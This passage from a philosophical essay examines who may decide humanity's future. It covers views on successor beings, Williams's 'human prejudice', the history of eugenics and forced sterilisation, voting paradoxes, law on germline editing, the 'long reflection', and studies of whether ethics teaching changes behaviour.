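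Parfit described an old-fashioned pact of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. A young socialist nobleman in Russia expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will become more conservative with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her. In middle age he does beg her, and she has to decide whether to keep her promise to the young man or do what her husband now asks.

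His wife can only block what he does with his land, but an overseer under a safety pact can restore his earlier values. That would be another value change, which the person he has become may not want. This is a good reason for Bostrom's time limit. Reversing a change after a week is much like waking someone from a bad dream, but reversing it after twenty years could destroy a marriage and a career that depend on the new values. Reversal also works badly for whole generations, because children have no earlier adult values to return to.

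### Those who would welcome successors

Some people would be content for beings quite unlike us to take over. Practical Ethics suggests that independent beings might continue our culture while traditional humans retired as their "proud parents". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly expected robots to inherit our culture and eventually go their own way, leaving humanity to fade like elderly parents.

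Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards, defended succession in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession is inevitable because nobody controls humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. He also said that people could choose whether to see these beings as their offspring and be proud, or to be horrified.

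Sutton's four steps are predictions. He may be right about what will happen, but the steps don't show that succession would be good, just as Spencer's account of evolved conduct didn't show that such conduct was better.

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AI, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He opposes a race to build a successor because he thinks an unworthy one would be a disaster.

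It's not clear how we could recognise a worthy successor. If its values went far beyond ours, we might be unable to tell whether they were better or only strange. Blackford raises a related problem for the economist Ted Chu, who argued in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) that human happiness is not an end in itself and that humanity should serve cosmic evolution by creating "cosmic beings". Blackford asks why anyone would be obliged to do this. Chu doesn't believe in a God who gives commands, and the goal doesn't clearly serve anything that most people want.

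We could at least judge successors by how they treated us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about imaginary aliens who might experiment on humans, argues that a truly moral civilisation would adopt a rule of non-interference. If so, successors' wanting to remove us against our will would be evidence that they were not worthy. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people who think of themselves as decent have often interfered with others. But it would be strange to call beings morally superior to us if they didn't meet a standard that most of us would want our own children to meet.

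### Loyalty to human beings

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought that being human is reason enough for people to favour human beings. He argued this in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains the argument and defends it against critics who call this view "speciesism", by analogy with racism.

Bernard Williams started from the claim that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, but he held that humans matter more to us than other beings do. A critic may say that a capacity such as rationality or sentience counts, rather than being human. Williams asked why those capacities should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts for the same reason. A critic who replies that they are simply better must imagine them being "cheered on by the universe".

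He then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought it would be perfectly intelligible to resist them out of loyalty to our species, as people resist others who want to absorb their culture. Speaking of Research quotes him as saying that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no support. Williams had pointed out that racists usually offer bad justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans mostly offer none. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that he admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice. This is fair to Williams but doesn't answer Savulescu's objection, because a racist who gave no reasons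 would be no better than one who gave bad ones.

Williams also noted that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and demand an explanation, which other animals will never do. This supports his case about animals, but it would not support the same case about conscious machines or altered people, who could demand an explanation.

The critic doesn't have to appeal to the universe either. The notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people can judge from a human point of view that humans are no more important than other creatures. We then have to ask which group loyalties are acceptable. Loyalty to one's family usually is, within limits, but most people think loyalty to one's race is not. Moderate loyalty to human beings seems more like family loyalty when it means refusing to be wiped out, and more like racial loyalty when it means mistreating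 someone who isn't human. Grau's position is moderate in this way, because he thinks a non-human could have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

Agar defended liberal eugenics but opposes radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argues that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. Radically enhanced people might be happy with their lives, but they could lose much of what we are right to value. For example, he fears that people who no longer aged would be so afraid of accidents that they would hardly dare to do anything, and would lose their attachment to the people they love now.

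Blackford doubts both Agar's theory and his predictions. He thinks humans share too few values to support a single human standard, and that the values they do share may include a wish to escape human limits. He also questions Agar's claim that radical enhancement would probably create a new species, since enhanced people might still marry and have children with everyone else. These objections don't answer Agar's worry about attachment, because someone who would stop loving her husband after a treatment has a good reason not to take it, whether or not she would still be human.

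### What the two sides disagree about

People on both sides talk about successors as though they all raised the same issue. Three imaginary successors show that they don't.

| Successor | Conscious? | Shares our values? | Descended from us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that carry on our culture but feel nothing | No | Only in how they behave | In a sense, because we built them |
| Kind aliens who like music and friendship | Yes | Largely | No |
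| Biological descendants who have come to enjoy cruelty | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who rejects only the machines cares mainly about consciousness. Bostrom is close to this view. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he also wants activities such as friendship and play to survive. Faggella also requires consciousness, but he wants successors to find new values rather than preserve ours, so he might think the aliens are too much like us.

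Someone who would choose the aliens over the cruel descendants puts shared values above kinship. Agar's argument is mostly about shared values, although he presents it as an argument about species. Bernard Williams cared about kinship as membership in the same species, and would have allowed us to resist even kind aliens who wanted to take our place. But he didn't say we must admire whatever our descendants become.

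Moravec and Sutton also appeal to kinship when they call machines our children or offspring, but they disagree with Williams about who counts as family. Biology can't settle this, because although the machines would share none of our genes, we already count adopted children as family. The comparison also ignores that, while parents usually hope their children will outlive them, hardly anyone wants children who will push them aside.

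Better evidence about consciousness would therefore settle only part of the dispute. If we learned that the digital successors in Future C would certainly be conscious, that future's expected well-being would rise tenfold, and one major objection to it would disappear. People who care about shared values would still want to know how the successors spent their time. Someone loyal to human beings could accept that the successors had good lives and still not want them to replace us.

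## Who has the authority to decide

Someone who had answered every question about successors correctly would still need the right to impose those answers on everyone else, just as a doctor who knows that her patient should have an operation still needs his consent. Over the past century, experts, governments and voting majorities have all decided, or tried to decide, what later generations should be like.

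### Experts and the UNESCO paper

In 1946 Julian Huxley ran the office that was setting up UNESCO, and he thought the new organisation needed a philosophy. According to an extract from his memoirs that UNESCO reprinted in its magazine, he took a fortnight off and wrote one while staying on a friend's farm on the Welsh coast.

Part of it was about eugenics. Huxley wrote that the two main aims of eugenics were to preserve human variety and to raise the average level of desirable qualities. He admitted that people might disagree about some qualities, but thought nobody could dispute the value of good health, high intelligence or a gift for mathematics or music. He knew that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years. In the meantime, he wanted UNESCO to inform the public so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

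He also wanted experts to have a good deal of influence over who held power. He distrusted slogans such as "majority rule", which he thought encouraged mediocrity, and he hoped psychologists would learn to identify the types of people who were unsuited to certain positions. For example, he would not let an over-rigid moralist be an arbiter of morals. He had just written a philosophy for the whole world in two weeks, but he did not consider how he might fare on such a test himself.

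UNESCO's Preparatory Commission, which had one representative from each government, ordered the pamphlet to be printed as an official document. Then Sir Ernest Barker, a historian and keen churchman who had quarrelled with Huxley about religion years before, protested that UNESCO would be adopting atheism disguised as humanism. He persuaded the other members to circulate the pamphlet with a statement that it expressed only Huxley's personal views. Bernhardt-Radu goes further in *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, writing that the Commission rejected the document and that Huxley's support for birth control upset some members. Huxley mentions no objection to the eugenics in his own account.

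Communists also disliked the philosophy. Lindsay (1946) reported in *The Future of UNESCO* that the Yugoslav observer at the organisation's first conference regretted its choice of a "philosophical Esperanto" over dialectical materialism. The conference made Huxley director-general for two years instead of the usual six, but more because of rivalry between Britain and the United States than because of his pamphlet.

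Huxley later decided that Barker had been right. He thought it would have been unfortunate to base UNESCO's work on any doctrine, and that a purely humanist one would have antagonised the major religions. This objection concerns authority, so it would hold even if everything in the pamphlet were true. But the Commission was not a very good safeguard. It acted because one member cared a great deal about religion, and the passages on eugenics were published with the rest of the pamphlet.

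UNESCO managed without an official philosophy. Beeby, Falla and McPhee (1947) wrote in *Report of the New Zealand Delegation to the First General Conference* that the delegates argued at length about means but agreed about ends. For example, they all wanted a campaign against illiteracy, at a time when perhaps half the people in the world could not read. A Catholic and a Marxist can both support that for their own reasons. But agreeing on what people should be like is much harder than agreeing that they should be able to read.

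Experts have some authority over facts. A geneticist can tell us whether a variant causes a disease, and we shouldn't settle that question by a vote. But she has no special knowledge of how much kindness is worth giving up for a few points of IQ. Aylward and colleagues also found that early geneticists disagreed about eugenics, so leaving the decision to geneticists would first have required someone to choose which of them should make it.

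### States that sterilised people

Governments had not waited for a philosophy. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one.

Virginia passed its sterilisation law in 1924, and officials chose Carrie Buck for a test case to show that it was constitutional. Buck was 18, and her foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already an inmate there, and a social worker testified that Carrie's baby, then a few months old, did not look quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and compared sterilisation with compulsory vaccination.

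The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed how poor the evidence was. Carrie had done well at school, and her daughter Vivian made the honour roll before dying at eight. Carrie's lawyer, a former member of the institution's board, barely contested the case.

| | Years | People sterilised (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 400,000 |
| United States | 1907–1970s | 60,000 to 70,000 |
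| Sweden | 1935–1975 | 63,000, some at their own request |
| Japan | 1948–1996 | 25,000, about 16,500 of them without consent |
| Alberta, Canada | 1928–1972 | 2,800 |

Of these governments, only Germany's was a dictatorship. Japan's parliament passed its law unanimously, three years after the war, and the country's Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional only in 2024. The US Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*, although in 1942 it struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the state to sterilise a man for repeatedly stealing chickens but not for repeatedly embezzling money.

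These programmes combined force with a judgement about whose children were worth having. Comparing them with governments that used only one of the two helps show which wrongs came from the force and which from the judgement.

During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, India's government coerced men into sterilisation without applying a eugenic standard. It wanted fewer births and was largely indifferent to who had them. The government set sterilisation quotas, officials withheld pay and permits from men who refused, and police rounded some men up. Doctors performed more than six million vasectomies in a single year. The men who were coerced had a serious complaint even though nobody had called their genes inferior.

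Singapore came close to the reverse in 1984. Its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, worried that women with degrees were having too few children. His government gave some of their children priority in school admissions and offered poorer, less educated women S$10,000 to be sterilised after one or two children. Nobody had to accept, though S$10,000 is hard for a poor family to refuse. Even without that pressure, the government would still have insulted these women by telling them that the country would be better off without their children. It dropped the school policy the following year, after losing votes in an election.

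Carrie Buck suffered both wrongs, as well as a mistake about the facts. Even if she had really had a heritable intellectual disability, she would still have had a right not to be sterilised. Holmes's comparison with vaccination also fails, because people can reasonably demand that their neighbours not infect them with smallpox, but they have no comparable claim that a stranger should not have a child.

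Defenders of liberal eugenics are right that coercion was most of what was wrong with earlier eugenics, but Singapore's policy shows that a government can also wrong people through the standard it applies to them, even when they are free to refuse.

### Voting in circles

If neither experts nor officials may decide for everyone, perhaps everyone should vote. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups. The first judges futures by total well-being, the second by closeness to present human life, and the third by achievement. Each group then ranks the three futures in the order given earlier for its standard.

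| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (total well-being) | C | A | B |
| Group 2 (closeness to us) | A | B | C |
| Group 3 (achievement) | B | C | A |

Groups 1 and 2 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 2 and 3 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But groups 1 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever future we pick, two-thirds of the voters would prefer one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

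A chairman could hide the cycle by holding only two votes. If A runs against B and the winner then runs against C, C wins. If B runs against C first, A wins, and if C runs against A first, B wins. Even if every voter were honest and well informed, the result would depend on whoever set the agenda.

One might hope that a cleverer voting system would avoid this. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to how clever it can be. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking and produce a ranking for the group, and he asked for four things:

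1. Whatever rankings the voters have, the rule ranks all the options without any cycles.
2. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. Majority voting between pairs fails the first because it can produce cycles. Other systems avoid cycles but fail another condition.

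For example, we could give two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three voters rank the futures A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Now the two voters learn that nobody in Future C would be conscious, and they change their ranking to B, A, C. A now gets 8 points and B still gets 7, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

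Many electorates have no cycle, so the theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible or meaningless. If everyone placed the futures on a line from least to most changed, and preferred those nearer to their own favourite, majority voting would always produce a winner. Group 1 breaks this pattern because it ranks C first, A second and B last, although B lies between A and C. If its ranking were C, B, A instead, B would beat both A and C. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had spent a weekend discussing an issue came somewhat closer to agreeing on such a line. But group 1 has a good reason to rank B last, since B has the smallest population, and it shouldn't change its ranking because of a weekend's discussion.

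Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A vote could count how strongly people feel, but then someone has to measure different people's feelings on the same scale. This is the same kind of problem that made it hard to combine total and average well-being.

A majority may have no right to what it votes for, even when its preference is clear. If 90% of people want everyone's children to be docile, the other 10% are entitled to refuse for their own children.

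### People who cannot consent

The people most affected, such as those who will live in 2300, can't vote on or consent to decisions made today. We also can't settle the question by asking what they would say, because each choice would probably produce people who approve of it.

Lack of consent can't by itself make a choice wrong, or it would be wrong to have children. We decide many things for people who cannot yet speak for themselves, usually through a trustee. When a family argues over a trust, for instance, a court may appoint someone to represent grandchildren who have not been born. That works because the representative can safely assume that the grandchildren would want the money. Someone representing the people of 2300 can assume that they will want clean water and will not want a fatal childhood disease, but not that they will be ambitious, religious or fond of solitude if we are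 deciding whether they will have those traits.

A few countries have appointed such representatives. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could delay bills while he studied them. It did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner from 2008 until a reorganisation turned the role into a deputy post. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a law requiring public bodies to consider the long term. The commissioner could not block a planned motorway near Newport, but she argued against it, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019, partly because of the cost.

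These officials can be useful on questions where nearly all possible descendants would want the same thing. On a question like the choice between A and B, a representative would have to use her own values and present them as those of future people. Present politicians can also abolish the job, as the Israeli post illustrates, and the people it protects can't complain.

### Supermajorities, vetoes and citizens' juries

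Another way to protect people who have no vote is to make large changes difficult. In the cycle above, each future beats another with exactly two-thirds of the vote, so if a change needed more than two-thirds, no proposal would pass and the cycle could not occur. This protection quickly makes change harder as the number of options grows. With three options, any threshold above two-thirds rules out a cycle, but with ten options it has to be above nine-tenths.

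A high threshold also favours whatever happens without a decision. That is reasonable if people would otherwise stay as they are and the proposed change is irreversible. But populations drift, as Iceland's has, and a minority that likes the drift could use the threshold to stop others from correcting it. A more sensible rule would require a supermajority only for changes that later generations could not undo, whatever their direction.

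A veto for each individual is too strong for decisions about humanity, since at least one of eight billion people will object to any proposal. It makes much more sense to give people a veto over decisions about their own body, which would have protected Carrie Buck from forced sterilization.

Citizens' assemblies are meant to improve the public's judgement. The organisers usually choose members by lot, let them question experts for several days and ask for recommendations. In 2020, John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in *Science* a global assembly on genome editing with at least 100 members, none of whom would have worked or campaigned on the subject. Smaller assemblies have met, including a British jury of 21 people in 2022, all with experience of genetic conditions in themselves or their families. They considered whether the government should look at changing the law to allow embryo editing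 for serious conditions, and most of them said it should.

These jurors knew much more than most voters about living with a genetic disease, but they were not typical of the public. A jury of people chosen at random, or of people who regard their condition as part of who they are, might have answered differently. An assembly can show what people think after hearing the arguments, but its decisions bind no one unless a government gives it that power. Its members also all belong to the present generation.

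### The law on editing embryos

Governments have already decided one such question, at least for now. Germline editing changes DNA that a child can pass on, and most laws that address it prohibit it.

The strongest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 1997. It allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. So it forbids editing an embryo to remove a disease from a family, but not a cancer treatment that accidentally affects a patient's sperm. The treaty binds about 30 states. Britain and Germany never signed it, although both have their own bans. A Council of Europe committee re-examined the article and concluded in 2021 that the conditions for changing it had not been met.

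UNESCO adopted its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in the same year as the Oviedo Convention. The declaration describes the genome as "in a symbolic sense" the heritage of humanity and mentions germline interventions as a practice that could be contrary to human dignity. Fifty years earlier, UNESCO's first director had hoped to make eugenics thinkable. The declaration does not bind states. Calling the genome the heritage of humanity also doesn't settle who may decide, because it could mean either that everyone must leave the genome alone or that everyone may help to improve it.

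National laws mostly determine whether heritable gene editing is allowed. Françoise Baylis and colleagues looked for rules in 106 countries and reported in 2020 that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, which some readers took for permission, but an existing statute appears to forbid it. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial.

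The best-known violation happened in China, where the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, a charge prosecutors used because the rules at the time were vague. China has since made implanting edited embryos a separate crime.

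### Calls for a moratorium

In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to work towards editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, had raised $30 million. Its founder said the company would start with laboratory research and not go further unless it could show editing was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

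In May of that year, three bodies that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They argued that the technique is not safe enough and that doctors have few good reasons to use it. Editing can cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and any mistake may pass to later generations. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can avoid it with embryo testing. (The three bodies know the subject well, but they also have an interest in keeping the public from confusing embryo editing with their own treatments, which alter cells in existing patients.)

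Supporters of editing reply that embryo testing can't help everyone. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, every embryo will normally inherit it. Such couples are rare, but a ten-year delay could deprive them of their only chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Peter Visscher, Julian Savulescu and colleagues argued in *Nature* in January 2025 that editing several variants at once might one day greatly reduce the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that this was unsafe and unproven, partly because scientists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect.

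People who object to heritable editing in principle think a moratorium is too weak. A ban that expires in ten years implies that the only problem is technical and that scientists will solve it by then. If Habermas is right that designing children for a purpose is wrong, better laboratory results would not make it acceptable.

An earlier proposal dealt more directly with authority. In 2019, Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists suggested that countries voluntarily forbid heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years and found "broad societal consensus" at home. Letting each country make the final decision makes the plan easier to accept, but edited people can move abroad and have children, so one country's decision to allow editing could still affect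 countries that forbid it. Lander's group also didn't specify how many people have to agree before there is a consensus.

The case for a moratorium is fairly strong now. A few couples would lose something important, but nobody has shown how to make the risks small. The case weakens as the technique gets safer, and then the disagreement about whether people may use it at all will matter more.

### Postponing the choice

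Some philosophers would go beyond a moratorium on one decision and postpone nearly all the large ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needs to work out which kind of future is best. He and William MacAskill call the second stage the "long reflection". People could still improve their lives in many ways during it, but they would avoid drastic, irreversible changes, such as replacing human values, until they had thought about them much more carefully.

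Forethought has developed a related idea that MacAskill calls "viatopia". A viatopia is a state of society from which people could find their way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be, whereas a utopia is the destination itself. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be low, a wide range of futures would remain possible, and people with many different moral views would have ways to argue and bargain with each other.

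Both proposals appeal to anyone who can't choose between A, B and C. If we stay roughly as we are, our descendants can still choose B or C later, but if we replace ourselves with digital successors, there may be nobody left to choose A. People who disagree about which option is best can therefore agree to wait. Waiting also leaves more of the decision to later people, who have a better claim to make it.

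But waiting is not neutral either. Someone who thinks enhancement would prevent a great deal of misery will count every century of reflection as a loss, because the people who live and die in the meantime never get the benefit. A society also cannot keep every option open. If it raises children to question everything, it makes it harder for their descendants to choose an unquestioning life.

The most serious objection is that an agreement to wait would be hard to enforce. Suppose 199 countries agree to wait and one does not. If its changes bring wealth or military power, the others will have to follow it or stop it. Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, that preventing such changes everywhere would take something like a world government with strong powers over what people may do. He thought such a government might never give up its control, and that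 the elites running it would come to dominate the discussion too. Bostrom's general term for such a power is a "singleton".

MacAskill accepts part of this. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he describes a "lock-in paradox", that people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making their own values permanent. He compares this to whether a tolerant society should tolerate the intolerant. It is a good comparison. Most tolerant societies ban a few things without becoming tyrannies, partly because their citizens can vote out a government that bans too much, or leave the country. Nobody could leave a worldwide ban, and the officials who enforced it would also have to decide which changes count as irreversible. A strict official might forbid embryo editing, radical schooling and settlements in space, while a lenient one might allow all three. Over a few centuries, their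 choices could shape humanity about as much as a target would.

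## Whether knowing what is valuable changes what people do

Postponing the choice of a future helps only if people act on what they eventually work out. Julian Huxley was confident they would. In his UNESCO paper, he divided the history of the universe into three parts. Stars change through physical forces, and living things through natural selection. Human societies change mainly through tradition, which lets each generation add to what the last one knew. Because people choose what to keep partly on purpose, Huxley thought "conscious selection", a struggle between ideas and values in people's minds, was increasingly replacing the struggle for existence.

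For this to improve anything, people have to see more clearly what is valuable, come to want it, act on it, and pass the change on. Any of these steps can fail. A smoker may realise that his health matters more than cigarettes and want to stop, but keep smoking. Or he may stop, and his children may start smoking anyway.

Huxley admitted that the values people bring into social evolution may be as primitive as unquestioning loyalty to a tribe. So people can choose among values consciously and still pick the worse ones.

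### Ethics professors

If knowing what is valuable leads people to act on it, ethicists, the philosophers who specialise in ethics, should behave a little better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* by surveying professors in five American states. They got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

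In the survey, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors how good or bad various acts were, and then what they did themselves. The questions covered voting, joining an academic society, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity and answering the survey honestly. They also checked some of the answers, for example by sending professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

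| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think it bad not to be an organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Are organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Average score for behaviour, out of 7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The score gives one point for each of seven kinds of behaviour, excluding charity and honesty. Differences in the score are no larger than chance would produce. Ethicists had stricter views on several questions but didn't behave better overall.

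The emails show how little an opinion can matter. Professors who thought it bad to ignore students' emails answered 63% of the ones they were sent, and the rest answered 61%. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student and received all three emails, only 31% answered all three. (Some said later that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised.)

This may be because thinking about ethics has no effect on anyone's views or conduct, because it reveals moral truths that don't motivate people, or because it mostly helps them justify what they were going to do anyway. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or how ethicists would have behaved if they had become chemists.

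The figures on meat are less discouraging than they look, because ethicists' opinions were clearly related to what they ate. Among ethicists who thought eating mammals was bad, 27% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of other ethicists. Ethicists as a whole were also 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten meat than professors outside philosophy, but the survey was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance. It would have needed about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 38%. However, ethicists were no less likely to have eaten meat than other philosophers, even though they were more likely to think it was wrong.

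Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat.

### A class on eating meat

Comparing professions can't show what teaching ethics does to people, because people choose their professions. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran an experiment instead. Schwitzgebel, who had found little difference among professors, expected no detectable effect on what students bought. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected students to buy less meat.

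The researchers started with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, and analysed data from the 1,143 who attended the relevant class. About half read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video with footage of factory farms. The others did the same kind of work on charitable giving.

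In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The decline lasted at least several weeks, and most of it seems to have come from many students cutting down a little, since hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

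One reason for caution is that the researchers could not assign students to the groups completely at random. Another is that, among students who used a $10 campus restaurant voucher from the researchers, only 10% in each group bought a meal without meat or fish. In Scientific American, the psychologist Nina Strohminger said she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She added that if one class could change what students ate, another nudge might change it back.

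A second experiment gave a similar result. For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) taught the same article to 730 students. Agreement that factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, and did not fall among 226 students who hadn't taken the class. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, which gave them about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

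The economist Andrew Jalil and his colleagues gave students at another Californian college a talk on how meat affects health and the climate. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%. After following the students for longer, Jalil's group reported in 2023 that the reduction had lasted three years, though at first it had seemed to disappear within a year.

It is less clear that students bought less meat because they had come to see that buying it was wrong. In the first Riverside experiment, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much meat they bought. Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most. The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians, and some told their students so. Cokelet and Singer think argument may have played a larger part.

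In the second experiment, teaching assistants with a variety of diets asked students at the end of class to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Of students whose assistant had described themselves as vegetarian, 31% pledged, compared with 20% of those whose assistant had described themselves as non-vegetarian. The share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, although every class had read the same article. One assistant said a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

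If Schwitzgebel is right, the experiments give Huxley only limited support, because a popular vegetarian might have had much the same effect without an argument, and a popular meat-eater might have had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

### Why both findings can be true

The two sets of results may be compatible, even though one class changed students' behaviour and a career in ethics apparently made no difference to how professors behaved. Ethics professors may have made whatever changes the subject was going to inspire while they were still students, and be less open to change now. Many of the non-ethicists they were compared with will have met the same arguments at university.

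Social influence could also explain both results, since people tend to do what those around them do. A student who discovers that several classmates are giving up meat learns something new about what is normal, but an ethicist can read many articles while still eating lunch with the same colleagues.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of professors also could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the one on students. If years of studying ethics had reduced professors' meat-eating by 7 points, they would probably have missed it.

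The step from wanting to acting looks like the weakest of those researchers have tested. In both Riverside experiments, agreement that factory-farmed meat was unethical changed by about twice as many percentage points as purchases did. These measure different things, but the same pattern appears more generally. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that changing people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36.

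We know less about the first step than the opinion figures suggest. Students changed their minds, but a survey can't show that they now understand the issue better. Someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with eating animals will say that the class misled the students. To call the change an improvement, we need something like the tests used to compare the rejection of slavery with the Hitler Youth.

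### Passing the change on

None of these researchers checked whether the students' friends ate less meat, or whether their children will. There isn't much theory to help either. Ehrlich and Levin (2005) wrote in *The Evolution of Norms* that nobody had yet explained cultural evolution nearly as well as biologists explain genetic evolution.

People do pass on values, since religions have lasted for thousands of years. But children also learn things their parents don't mean to teach. In an experiment published in 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek let children watch an adult who had won some money in a game. The adult either gave part of it to charity or kept it all, and preached either generosity or greed. The adult's behaviour affected how much the children gave away afterwards, but the preaching did not.

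If families work in the same way, a father who tells his children that eating meat is wrong while he grills a steak will mostly teach them to eat meat. Failing to act on a value would then also make it harder to pass on.

### A science of intentional change

David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist, and three colleagues in psychology and prevention research were more optimistic about whole societies. In *Evolving the future* (Wilson, Hayes and colleagues, 2014), they argued that people already know how to change behaviour and culture on purpose, but that the successful examples are scattered across fields that rarely read each other's work.

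They proposed evolution as a common framework. All species can adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime, sometimes in ways that resemble natural selection. The immune system makes many different antibodies and multiplies the ones that fit an infection. A child tries various ways of getting attention and repeats the ones that succeed. People can also combine words and ideas into endless new variants, much as sexual reproduction recombines genes. If this is right, people can manage change by altering which variants succeed.

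One of their main examples was the Good Behavior Game, which teachers play with young children during ordinary lessons. According to *Playing the long game*, the teacher divides the class into teams and gives them four rules: work quietly, be polite, ask before leaving their seats and follow instructions. Every team that breaks the rules four times or fewer wins a reward.

Researchers have tested the Good Behavior Game in at least 14 randomised trials. *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects* describes one in which classes that played it had 24% less problem behaviour by the end of second grade, and 26% fewer of the children had smoked by eighth grade. Kellam, Mackenzie and colleagues report in *The Good Behavior Game and the future of prevention and treatment* that children who played it in Baltimore in the 1980s also had lower rates of drug and alcohol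 disorders at ages 19 to 21, and that fewer had gone to prison for violent crimes.

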